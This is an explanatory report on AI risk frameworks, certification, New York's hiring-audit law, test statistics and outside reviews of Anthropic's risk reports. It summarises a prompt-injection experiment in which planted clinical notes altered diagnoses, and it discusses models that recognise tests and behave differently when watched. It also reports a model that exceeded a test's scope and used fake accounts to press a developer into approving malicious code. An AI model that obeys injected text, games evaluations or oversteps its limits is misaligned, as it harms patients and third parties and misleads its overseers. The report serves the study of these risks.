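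Concentration of power is a harder case, because the companies best placed to limit it have the least reason to do so. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* argues that no company will write binding rules about its own market concentration. If so, adding the category to a voluntary framework would change little, and only legislators or competition authorities could fill the gap. People disagree about whether AI systems have any welfare to protect, so leaving AI welfare out of a framework may reflect either a position on that question or a wish to avoid it.

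The MIT AI Risk Initiative also surveys experts, because counting documents can't show which gaps matter most. The survey covers which risks will cause the most severe harm, who is vulnerable, who is responsible and how much mitigation would help. The experts consider two scenarios, business as usual and pragmatic mitigation.

The survey and the map measure different things, so a risk with low coverage and a high severity rating does not necessarily need a new rule. A framework misses an opportunity to reduce harm when it omits a risk that experts expect to be severe as things stand but much milder with practical measures. If experts expect those measures to make little difference, adding the risk to a checklist would probably not help much, and research into better measures would come first. Expert ratings are also forecasts, so they should carry less weight than records of actual harm where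 good records exist.

### Who chooses the categories?

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) names the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House gave instructions to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

Each of these topics has some counterpart in the Generative AI Profile, under the headings for information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. The instruction covers the framework but does not mention the profile. NIST could also delete a reference to workforce diversity without dropping tests for biased outputs. But if NIST did extend the change to the profile, it could affect up to three of the profile's twelve headings.

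The administration presented the instruction as a way to protect free speech. Supporters can argue that including these topics in the first place was also a political choice, and that a federal agency should not help decide what counts as misinformation. That concern is fair, particularly where the facts are in dispute, but it applies less to a bank assistant that misstates a fee, since anyone can check the price list.

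The same plan gave NIST a new interest in the content of model outputs. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) quotes an instruction to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and lists a report that DeepSeek's models advance such narratives. Testing whether a Chinese model repeats propaganda is legitimate, but it is also a test of information integrity. The government has therefore kept part of a risk category whose name it wants removed.

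NIST had not published a revised framework by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the instruction, and the 2023 version remained online. The March slides list the revision among future work, and NIST's website still described it as in progress in August.

The name change from AI to "super intelligence" happened much faster. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's main page on AI, took its present form on 30 September 2026, one day after the executive order. It still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Giella reports that in early December President Trump called the new term "much more accurate".

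When the revision appears, its effect on a US bank will depend on what other rules apply. Federal law would still forbid the bank to discriminate between loan applicants by race, so the bank would have reason to keep testing its credit model for bias whatever NIST deletes. No comparable federal law requires the bank to measure its assistant's energy use, and it might well stop if NIST no longer suggested it.

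## How widely are the frameworks used, and does using them help?

Deleting a heading from a framework changes little if few organisations act on the headings. Counting those that do requires a definition of "using" a framework, because a company can mean any of four things by it: its staff know about the framework, it has written a policy based on it, it runs the controls the policy describes, or an outsider has confirmed some of this. For example, a bank whose policy forbids its assistant to give out unapproved telephone numbers has a control only if something checks the assistant's replies.

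| Meaning of "use" | Most direct evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Surveys of staff | Mentions in annual reports |
| Written policy | The policy itself | A manager's word that one exists |
| Controls in operation | Tests of the running system | Lists and disclosures the organisation compiles itself |
| Outside confirmation | Registers of certificates, published audits | The company's own announcement |

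Customers depend mostly on the controls, which are also the hardest of the four to observe from outside.

### What surveys can show

Surveys reach many organisations quickly, but they record what managers believe or are willing to admit. ITPro's 2023 article *Gartner urges CISOs to adopt new forms of trust and risk management* (CISOs are chief information security officers) reported that more than a third of businesses investing in generative AI were also investing in tools to secure AI applications. The figure probably comes from Gartner's survey of 150 IT and security leaders that year. For a sample that small, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way, and a company that is "investing" in a tool may not be using it yet. The figure also predates most companies' use of AI agents.

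BSI, the British standards body, ran a newer and larger poll. For *Trust in AI* (2025), it polled more than 850 business leaders in eight countries in February 2025 and again in August, so the two rounds can be compared for a trend. There were only about 106 leaders per country, so the margin of error on any national figure is close to ten percentage points. BSI also compared the answers with companies' annual reports to see whether leaders' views differed from what their companies publish. This is a useful check on consistency, but both sources rely on companies' descriptions of themselves. BSI also sells certification, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

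In a survey, the wording of a question can matter more than the size of the sample. A bank director who is asked whether the bank "has AI governance" may say yes because a committee has met twice. If the survey asks how many of the bank's AI systems had a risk assessment in the past year, the same director has to look up the answer.

### How many certificates exist?

Certificates are easier to count because an outside body has to issue each one. Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement from Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies, describes the first edition of the yearly count to include ISO/IEC 42001. The count covers certificates issued by accredited certifiers and valid on 31 December 2025.

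The survey found more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards it covers. Three standards account for about 2.95 million of these: ISO 9001 for quality (1,611,729), ISO 14001 for environmental management (739,390) and ISO 45001 for workplace safety (599,532). The others, including ISO/IEC 42001, account for the remaining 330,000 or so. For comparison, ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, had 96,709 certificates a year earlier, according to ISO (2025).

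Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology provider, said in an October 2026 press release that it was among fewer than 400 holders of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate worldwide (LiveNews.co.nz, *Among the Giants*, 2026). Aventra benefits from making its certificate sound rare, so the figure is advertising rather than a count. If it were right, there would be at least 240 information security certificates for every AI certificate.

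Official certificate totals are an imprecise measure of adoption, because one certificate can cover several sites (the average for ISO 9001 is 1.5) and one company can hold several certificates. Totals also change for reasons unrelated to adoption. For example, some certifiers took part in ISO's survey one year and not the next (ISO, 2014). With a new standard, growth may partly reflect certifiers gaining accreditation. The UK's accreditation service approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 about two years after the standard came out, according to CEPA, a policy research centre.

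The largest suppliers already hold certificates. CEPA lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. Thousands of customers may build on one supplier's services, so the standard has more influence than one would expect from a few hundred certificates. But the certificates are limited in scope. When AWS announced its certificate in November 2024, it covered four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. An auditor returned a year later and recorded no findings. Neither the certificate nor the audit covers what a bank does with an assistant it builds on Bedrock.

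### Who requires the frameworks?

Some companies adopt a framework because a customer asks for it. Aventra promises in a press release that certification lets clients skip vendor reviews that take months. This is a sales claim, but it explains why a company might want a certificate whether or not the work makes its AI safer. CEPA expects many companies to hold two credentials, ISO/IEC 42001 and a European standard on quality management for providers of high-risk AI. The European standard was published in July 2026 and still awaits formal recognition. CEPA warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost, in which case whether a company is certified will partly depend on its size.

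Fewer government requirements already apply, partly because the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems. New York City's agencies must report their algorithmic tools every year. The city said its March 2026 report listed a record number, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Agencies report their own tools, so the record could reflect more tools or more complete reporting. Government Technology reported that an earlier audit of New York State's own agencies, covering 2019 to November 2024, found too little central guidance and oversight.

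### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, gave researchers a rare chance to compare what a law requires of companies with what they do. It covers certain automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must check each tool every year for race and gender bias, and the employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The fines are $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

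The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* defines as a group's success rate divided by the most successful group's rate. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign of discrimination.

Researchers found very few public audits under New York City's AI audit law. Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black found results from five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) then had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants.

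The study could not establish whether the other 373 employers broke the law. The law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether their tools fall within its scope. An employer whose recruiters look at a score and then make their own decisions might conclude that it needs no audit, and it does not have to publish its reasons. Some employers may never have used such a tool, and others may have stopped using one. The students may also have missed audits that had been posted. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because the absence of an audit is consistent with both obeying the law and breaking it.

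The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers had a tool covered by the law, which nobody outside the companies knows. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers had such a tool, but 9% if 200 did.

The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair, but an employer with a bad result has good reason to drop the tool or decide that the law does not cover it.

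### What inspectors found

The New York State Comptroller's auditors, who could ask questions that students could not, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible had examined 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, AI Audits USA reports. The difference shows how much a count of violations depends on who checks. The 17 instances do not show that half the companies broke the law, because they are only potential violations and one company may account for several.

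According to the Comptroller's summary, reprinted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble where employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. It thus faced much the same problem as the students. Complaints could not solve this problem, since applicants often do not know that a tool screened them. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department was inconsistent in taking complaints and did little enforcement on its own initiative. Their firm sells bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. The city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

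### An experiment in a medical application

The New York evidence covers whether employers carried out audits, but not whether the audits made hiring fairer. At least one experiment has tested the effects of using AI TRiSM. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent*, redesigned an application that writes hospital reports along AI TRiSM lines, then attacked both the original and the new version. The patients were fictional, but the chest X-rays came from a public collection.

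In the original design, one AI agent had access to every tool and all the data. The application assembled the agent's instructions from copies of records stored on the user's side, where a logged-in user could alter them. It also used the same conversation for all users, so an attacker could retrieve another patient's report.

The redesign divides the work among four agents. One decides which steps a report needs, another finds the patient's record, a third looks up similar X-rays and runs a separate program that estimates the probability of Covid-19, and the last writes the report. Each agent receives only the data for its own step and starts without any conversation history. The application's server now assembles the instructions. A filter screens each request for signs of prompt injection, a list limits which tools each agent may call, and a final check looks for unauthorised calls.

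Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each of three routes. Some hid instructions in the free-text fields where clinicians write notes, others hid them in the library of reference X-rays, and the rest altered requests on their way to the server. Kearns ran each attack once on each of five small, cheap models, for a total of 300 trials on the original design. The redesign had only 200 trials, because altered requests no longer reached the agents' instructions and Kearns did not run those attacks again.

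| Attacks | Success against original design | Success against redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Through the X-ray library | 31% | 10% |
| Through clinical notes | 42% | 25% |
| Through altered requests | 59% | Not run |
| *The first two routes, by goal:* | | |
| Change the diagnosis, through the X-ray library | 48% | 20% |
| Change the diagnosis, through clinical notes | 77% | 73% |
| Reveal data, misuse tools or replace the report | 22% | 2.5% |

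The redesign also improved the reports when there was no attack. Across 800 reports, the share that met all of Kearns's criteria, such as complete fields and no invented content, rose from 72.5% to 86.5%. Cost per report rose by no more than 20% for four of the five models, but by 51% for the smallest one on Covid-19 reports. Typical waiting times grew by 5 to 72 seconds.

The results are most useful when grouped by the goal of the attack, although Kearns grouped them this way only after seeing them. Attacks that needed something the redesign withheld, such as another patient's record or a forbidden tool, almost all failed. An attack that changes the diagnosis doesn't need anything the redesign withheld, because stating a diagnosis is part of the agent's job. Two false physician's notes that dictated a probability of Covid-19 worked on every model in both designs.

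The one-cent payment works the same way. The assistant normally gives customers the bank's telephone number, so restricting its data and tools would not stop it from giving them the fraudster's number. Kearns proposes that ordinary software write the test results into the report after the model has finished, so that injected text cannot change them. A bank could insert its fraud line from a fixed record in the same way. Kearns has not tested this idea.

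### Was it the framework?

Kearns changed all the controls together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had worked before, but it let through five that had failed. According to the logs, the list of permitted tools stopped six of the 43 and the filter stopped at most six more. The other 31 may have failed because of the division of data, the move to the server, the final check (which kept no log of its decisions) or chance, since each attack ran only once.

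Kearns did not measure the effect of several other controls, including the logging of agents' actions, the separate versions of each agent, and the X-ray evidence meant to make reports more trustworthy. Kearns also did not measure the fairness of the reports, though fairness is one of the five AI TRiSM principles Kearns worked from.

One person wrote the attacks, built the defences and judged the outcomes, knowing which design had produced each one. Nobody tried to adapt the attacks to the finished defences, as a real attacker would. Kearns works for a partner of the company whose platform the application runs on, though the employer had no role in the study. These weaknesses probably do not explain all of the drop in successful attacks, because the drop is so large. It also remained in a stricter test that counted each attack scenario once instead of once per model.

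A harder problem is that the experiment compares an insecure design with a secure one, not a team that had the framework with a team that did not. The insecure design was a real application, so its flaws are realistic. But a competent security engineer who had never heard of AI TRiSM would also have moved the instructions to the server and cut the agent's access. The experiment is good evidence for the combined effect of those controls, but it provides little evidence about whether Gartner's framework leads people to adopt them.

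### Gartner's 50%

ITPro reported that Gartner forecast an advantage of "up to" 50% by 2026 in AI adoption, meeting business goals and user satisfaction for firms that put AI TRiSM into practice. Even a 1% advantage would fit that forecast. The year is almost over, and probably nobody has measured the result, because the forecast does not specify which firms to compare or how to express progress towards a business goal as a percentage.

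The rise in accuracy that Kearns reports, from 72.5% to 86.5%, can be expressed as a gain of 14 percentage points, a 19% increase in accurate reports or a 51% drop in faulty ones. A supporter of the forecast could cite the 51% and a sceptic the 14 points, but neither figure tests the forecast, because Kearns did not measure adoption, business goals or user satisfaction.

### Careful firms adopt frameworks

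A finding that firms using a framework had fewer incidents than other firms would be weak evidence that frameworks help, because careful firms are more likely to adopt them.

Certified banks can have fewer AI incidents than other banks even if certification has no effect, because careful banks may be more likely to get certified. Suppose 100 careful banks have two incidents a year each and 100 careless banks have six. If 80 of the careful banks and 20 of the careless ones get a certificate that changes nothing, the certified banks will average 2.8 incidents a year, 46% fewer than the average of 5.2 at the others. The bias can also run the other way, since a bank that starts monitoring its systems will find incidents it used to miss.

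Researchers faced the same difficulty with older management standards. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies and compared those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster in sales and employment. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching companies this way removes differences recorded in the data, such as industry and size, but not differences in how conscientious the managers are, unless those show up in something the researchers matched on.

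Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that those certified to ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than the rest. They controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, which are reasonable signs of how careful it already was. They also modelled the decision to seek certification alongside its results, but that correction depends on how accurately they modelled the decision.

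These studies give some reason to expect that a management standard can change what an organisation does, even with fairly weak enforcement. Their findings do not transfer directly to AI, because a factory's emissions are easier to define than an AI system's errors, and because US facilities had to report pollution whether or not they were certified. No comparable public record covers the AI systems of certified and uncertified companies. The ISO 9001 results also show that a standard can accompany business success without much change in a particular harm, such as the cost of injuries. A certificate for AI could likewise attract customers without lowering the error rate.

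### A comparison that would answer the question

A trial could avoid self-selection by assigning the framework at random. To test its effect on design, researchers could give 40 teams of programmers the same insecure application. Half would get the framework, and the other half an ordinary security brief and the same amount of time. Testers would then attack every version without knowing which team had built it. This would separate the framework's effect from that of general competence, which Kearns's experiment could not do. Adding the main controls one at a time to a single version would show which of them make it harder to attack.

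Testing whether certification helps would require a trial with whole organisations. A government could offer to pay for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, invite small companies to apply and choose among them by lottery. The companies that lost would get the same offer a year or two later. Since every applicant would have wanted the certificate and the lottery would have separated them, the two groups should be about equally careful at the start. Researchers would have to compare all the winners with the losers, including winners that never finished the process, because companies that give up are probably less organised.

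Whether such a trial is affordable would depend on the outcome it measured. Suppose one company in ten has a serious AI incident each year and certification halves that. The trial would need about 430 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would be more than twice the number of companies that Aventra says hold the certificate worldwide. The trial could use fewer companies if testers planted the same faults and attacks in every company's systems, before the lottery and a year after it, and counted how many the controls caught. They would also need to measure wrong answers to ordinary questions, since a company could get better at stopping attacks while its assistant kept quoting old fees.

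The EU exempts systems launched before its high-risk duties begin, which may allow a cheaper but weaker comparison. Researchers could compare credit models launched just before the deadline with those launched just after, if regulators collected the same data on both. But lenders know the date in advance, and those with the weakest models have the most to gain from launching early.

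## What can tests, audits and certificates show about a deployed system?

A bank that has to decide this month whether to keep its assistant running can't wait for trials like these. It can test the assistant, look at its own and its suppliers' certificates, and read what outsiders have published about the company that trained the underlying model. Each kind of evidence is useful but supports a narrower claim than the bank's directors would like.

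### Designing a test

NIST's risk framework leaves the design of tests to the organisation, but in 2026 NIST published two drafts with more guidance. The first, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software gives to a model and scores, such as 500 questions about bank fees with known answers. Its advice covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST considers benchmarks particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective. The 500 questions would test whether the assistant states fees correctly, but not whether customers understand its answers.

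The second draft is broader. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a way for an organisation to build its own assessment. The organisation tests a system through a set of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks". Each block relates to something the organisation wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages, which the bank might apply to its assistant as follows:

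1. Articulate and organise. The bank states what it needs to know, for example whether a stranger's payment can make the assistant give out a false telephone number.
2. Define and construct. It makes resistance to hidden instructions one block and accuracy about fees another. An event might be a week in which testers plant instructions in payment references, and a tool might be a program that checks every telephone number in the replies.
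3. Apply and measure. The bank runs the events and collects the data.
4. Synthesise and interrogate. It works out which conclusions the data support. If the testers wrote all their instructions in English, the bank has learned nothing about attacks in Polish.

The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, thinks this is a strength but expects pressure to turn the method into a checklist. NIST's draft warns of the same danger by citing Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being a good one once people aim for it. Before relying on any result, Marks would ask, among other things, what the organisation did not test. That question is especially useful when a vendor supplies the results, because the vendor may have tested the system for a different use from the bank's.

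An organisation that runs several kinds of test must also combine the results. A report by NIST (2025) proposes "measurement trees", which bring different kinds of evidence together in a form that readers can explore. This should be safer than a plain average, which obscured a leak in the merger example because the other two scores were good.

NIST is also preparing a general document on TEVV for standards bodies to take up, and expects them to change it. For now, there is no TEVV test, so a supplier cannot accurately advertise a system as having "passed TEVV".

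### How many clean trials are enough?

A single failure proves that a system can fail, but a run of successes is harder to interpret because the tester may have been lucky.

Suppose the assistant gives a wrong answer to a proportion *p* of requests. The bank tests it on *n* requests, drawn independently and at random from the kind that customers send. The chance of seeing no failures at all is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

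If that chance is below 5%, the bank can reject that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The highest failure rate it cannot reject is the one that makes that chance exactly 5%. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

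| Failure rate to rule out | Failures a month at 50,000 requests | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 500 | 300 |
| Above 0.1% | 50 | 3,000 |
| Above 0.01% | 5 | 30,000 |
| Above 0.002% | 1 | 150,000 |

Even if the assistant made no mistakes in 3,000 trials, it could still give almost 50 wrong answers a month. To show that it makes no more than one mistake a month, the bank would have to test it on three months' worth of requests.

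Somebody also has to mark the answers. At a minute each, 3,000 answers take 50 hours and 150,000 take 2,500 hours. Software can mark them faster, but if it misses half the wrong answers, the bank needs twice as many trials to reach the same conclusion.

If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%, and the bank would need roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to get back to 0.1%. A vendor might instead start the test again. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, so a vendor that runs the whole test 14 times has a better than even chance of at least one clean run to show its customers. A buyer therefore needs to know about every run, including any the vendor abandoned.

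### When the calculation stops working

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Writing 3,000 different questions is tedious, so testers often write 100 and have a language model produce 30 versions of each, without noticing that this breaks the assumption. If the assistant always gets all 30 versions of a question right or all 30 wrong, the bank has only 100 independent trials. The upper limit is then 3%, or 1,500 wrong answers a month.

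The trials must also resemble real use, which changes as the users change. Suppose that after launch the bank offers the assistant to small businesses, which soon send 2% of all requests, and the assistant gets 5% of their questions wrong. That adds 50 wrong answers a month, which the original test could not have detected because it contained no questions from businesses.

Attackers are a worse problem because they don't choose their inputs at random. A fraudster who finds one payment reference that works can send it to thousands of customers. For security, the bank needs to know whether a determined person can find such an input, which a failure rate on ordinary questions does little to show.

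The 3,000 trials tested only one version of the assistant, and the supplier of the underlying model may replace that version a month later. Results for the old version give some reason for hope about the new one, but the bank has no trials of the new version. It could rerun a smaller set of questions after each update and keep the full test for major updates, accepting a higher upper limit between full tests.

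Finally, some AI systems can recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the AI developer's public account of the dangers its models pose, acknowledges that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. If a system recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well whenever it did, only about 300 of 3,000 clean trials would be informative, and the upper limit would be 1% instead of 0.1%. The bank would not know which trials were informative or how many, and there might be none.

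A recent case shows how hard it can be to tell what a test reveals about a deployed system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Either training had improved, in which case customers should see the same improvement, or the newer models could tell that they were in a test, in which case customers might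 not see it.

It is also easy to read too much into the 9 failures in 43 runs. The rate is 21%, but with so few runs the true figure could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. It applies only to the test conditions, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its general releases. The test is strong evidence that the model can do such things, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would do them while working for a bank.

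A model trained on the test questions may score well because it has memorised the answers. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with image analysis. Keeping the questions hidden prevents memorisation, but a model might still recognise them as test questions.

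### From scope statement to yearly visit

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the bank's processes. To get one whose scope includes its assistant, the bank would first write a scope statement, such as "the use of AI in retail customer service". It would then complete its risk and impact assessments and its Statement of Applicability, run an internal audit, have its managers review the results, and hire a certifier.

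ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, divides the first audit into two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the documents and decide whether the bank is ready. In stage two, they interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether the bank does what its documents describe. The bank must correct any major failure before it gets the certificate, and someone who did not carry out the audit must make the final decision for the certifier. The auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance visit, which need not cover everything, and a fuller audit takes place before the three-year certificate expires.

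ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. The most important ones cover what auditors must know about AI and how much time they must spend on an audit. This should improve audits noticeably, since an auditor who knows only information security might accept a test log without asking whether its 3,000 questions were really 100 questions reworded. However, these audits still assess the management system rather than the deployed AI system.

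### A valid certificate for a faulty assistant

Suppose the bank's procedure requires staff to test the assistant on 200 questions before each release and to approve the release if the assistant gets no more than two wrong. Before the latest release, the assistant got one wrong. Staff recorded the result, a manager signed it, and the bank launched the new version. An auditor who examines this record will find that everyone followed the procedure and, as with the credit model, may have no objection.

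One failure in 200 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.4%, or some 1,200 wrong answers a month. The assistant may therefore be giving hundreds of customers wrong answers every week, even though the certificate is valid and the auditor was competent.

An audit can also miss failures because it checks only a sample. Suppose the bank changed its AI systems 40 times during the year and staff skipped the tests for two of those changes. An auditor who checks five changes at random has a 76% chance of missing both. Checking all 40 would reveal them, but the audit would take longer and cost the bank more.

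A certificate is still good evidence that someone is responsible for the assistant and that the bank has a procedure for dealing with faults. A customer could not easily check either of these alone, and a company without them would probably be slower to correct a wrong telephone number. A buyer should ask for the latest test results along with the scope statement and the Statement of Applicability.

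### What METR found

Outside reviewers can go further and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The best-documented examples involve developers of the underlying models, particularly Anthropic, which has let the non-profit evaluator METR review several of its reports.

Part of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It supported this with eight main claims, including that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

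In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

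If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that argument no longer applies when a more capable model replaces it. An argument based on well-tested safeguards might still apply, at least partly. A company that quoted only METR's agreement would leave out the reason for it, which is the part of the review most relevant to the company's next model.

For METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to small changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions.

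Even with this limited access, the reviewers saw examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version alone could have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

### More access, more redaction

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

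The first results, published on 5 November, concerned AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could state its main conclusions freely in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

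So METR saw more than it had for the misalignment review, but the public saw a smaller share of the evidence METR relied on. The new terms did include one valuable protection, METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under the earlier terms, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Outsiders would then have been unable to tell whether the review had reached a bad result or had never been done, the same problem faced by the students who looked for bias audits in New York.

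### Is METR independent enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff for the task and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would have to step aside if it followed the legal rules for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

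Gyges is right about authority, since a US bank cannot dismiss the OCC's examiners because it dislikes their findings. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it is weaker, because METR has criticised Anthropic in public more than once. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found most of the evidence clearly presented, but in a review published that May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. These reviews show that METR will publish unwelcome findings, but not whether a reviewer with no friends at Anthropic would have been harsher.

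Independence also conflicts with competence. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of the most advanced models can go wrong, and few people have learned this without working at an AI company or alongside people who do. A strict rule against social ties would exclude many qualified evaluators. One compromise is to let these evaluators gather the evidence and have people with no ties to the company decide what conclusions it supports. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes's article that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If others can repeat a test, they don't have to trust the first evaluator as much.

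Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially. ISO certifiers could not meet that standard, because they depend on fees from the companies they inspect. They may not sell a client advice on building the management system they certify, and accreditation bodies check their work, but a strict certifier can still lose business to a lenient one. A regulator could remove the incentive to be lenient by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors itself. Companies would probably object to losing control of the price and the timetable, and for small companies that objection would be reasonable.

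### Should the evidence be public?

Anthropic's reasons for keeping some safety information private are that criminals could use it and that some of it is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to make up for this secrecy by studying the private evidence and publishing their conclusions, along with as much of the evidence as they can share.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR investigator not writing on METR's behalf, argues that much more of the evidence should be public. Cotra considers companies' safety claims too vague to verify, and so thinks investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. Publishing it would let outside scientists draw their own conclusions and would expose weak or overfriendly evaluators. Cotra accepts that perfect openness is impossible and notes that METR's own investigation of the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face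 included an account of its methods but not its prompts or code.

Cotra also wants rival companies to learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it, while Anthropic made its November redactions to keep rivals from learning too much. These aims are compatible for evidence about how well a monitoring system catches bad behaviour, but they conflict for evidence about how fast AI is accelerating research, because the facts that reveal the danger could also help a competitor. A reasonable rule would be for companies to publish the monitoring evidence by default and justify each exception.

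Outside review can help even before the reviewer reaches a conclusion. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR in August noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Preparing material for an outsider exposed the gap in this case, though an internal deadline might have had the same effect.

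### Grading the audits themselves

All the reviews described here could be called "independent", although one was based on a single document and another on months of internal data. Two proposals would make such differences easier to see.

The UK government's September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance lists uneven quality, a shortage of skills and poor access to information as obstacles. The government plans a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework as steps towards professional certification for auditors. This is a modest start, but the order is sensible because certifying auditors' competence requires defining it first.

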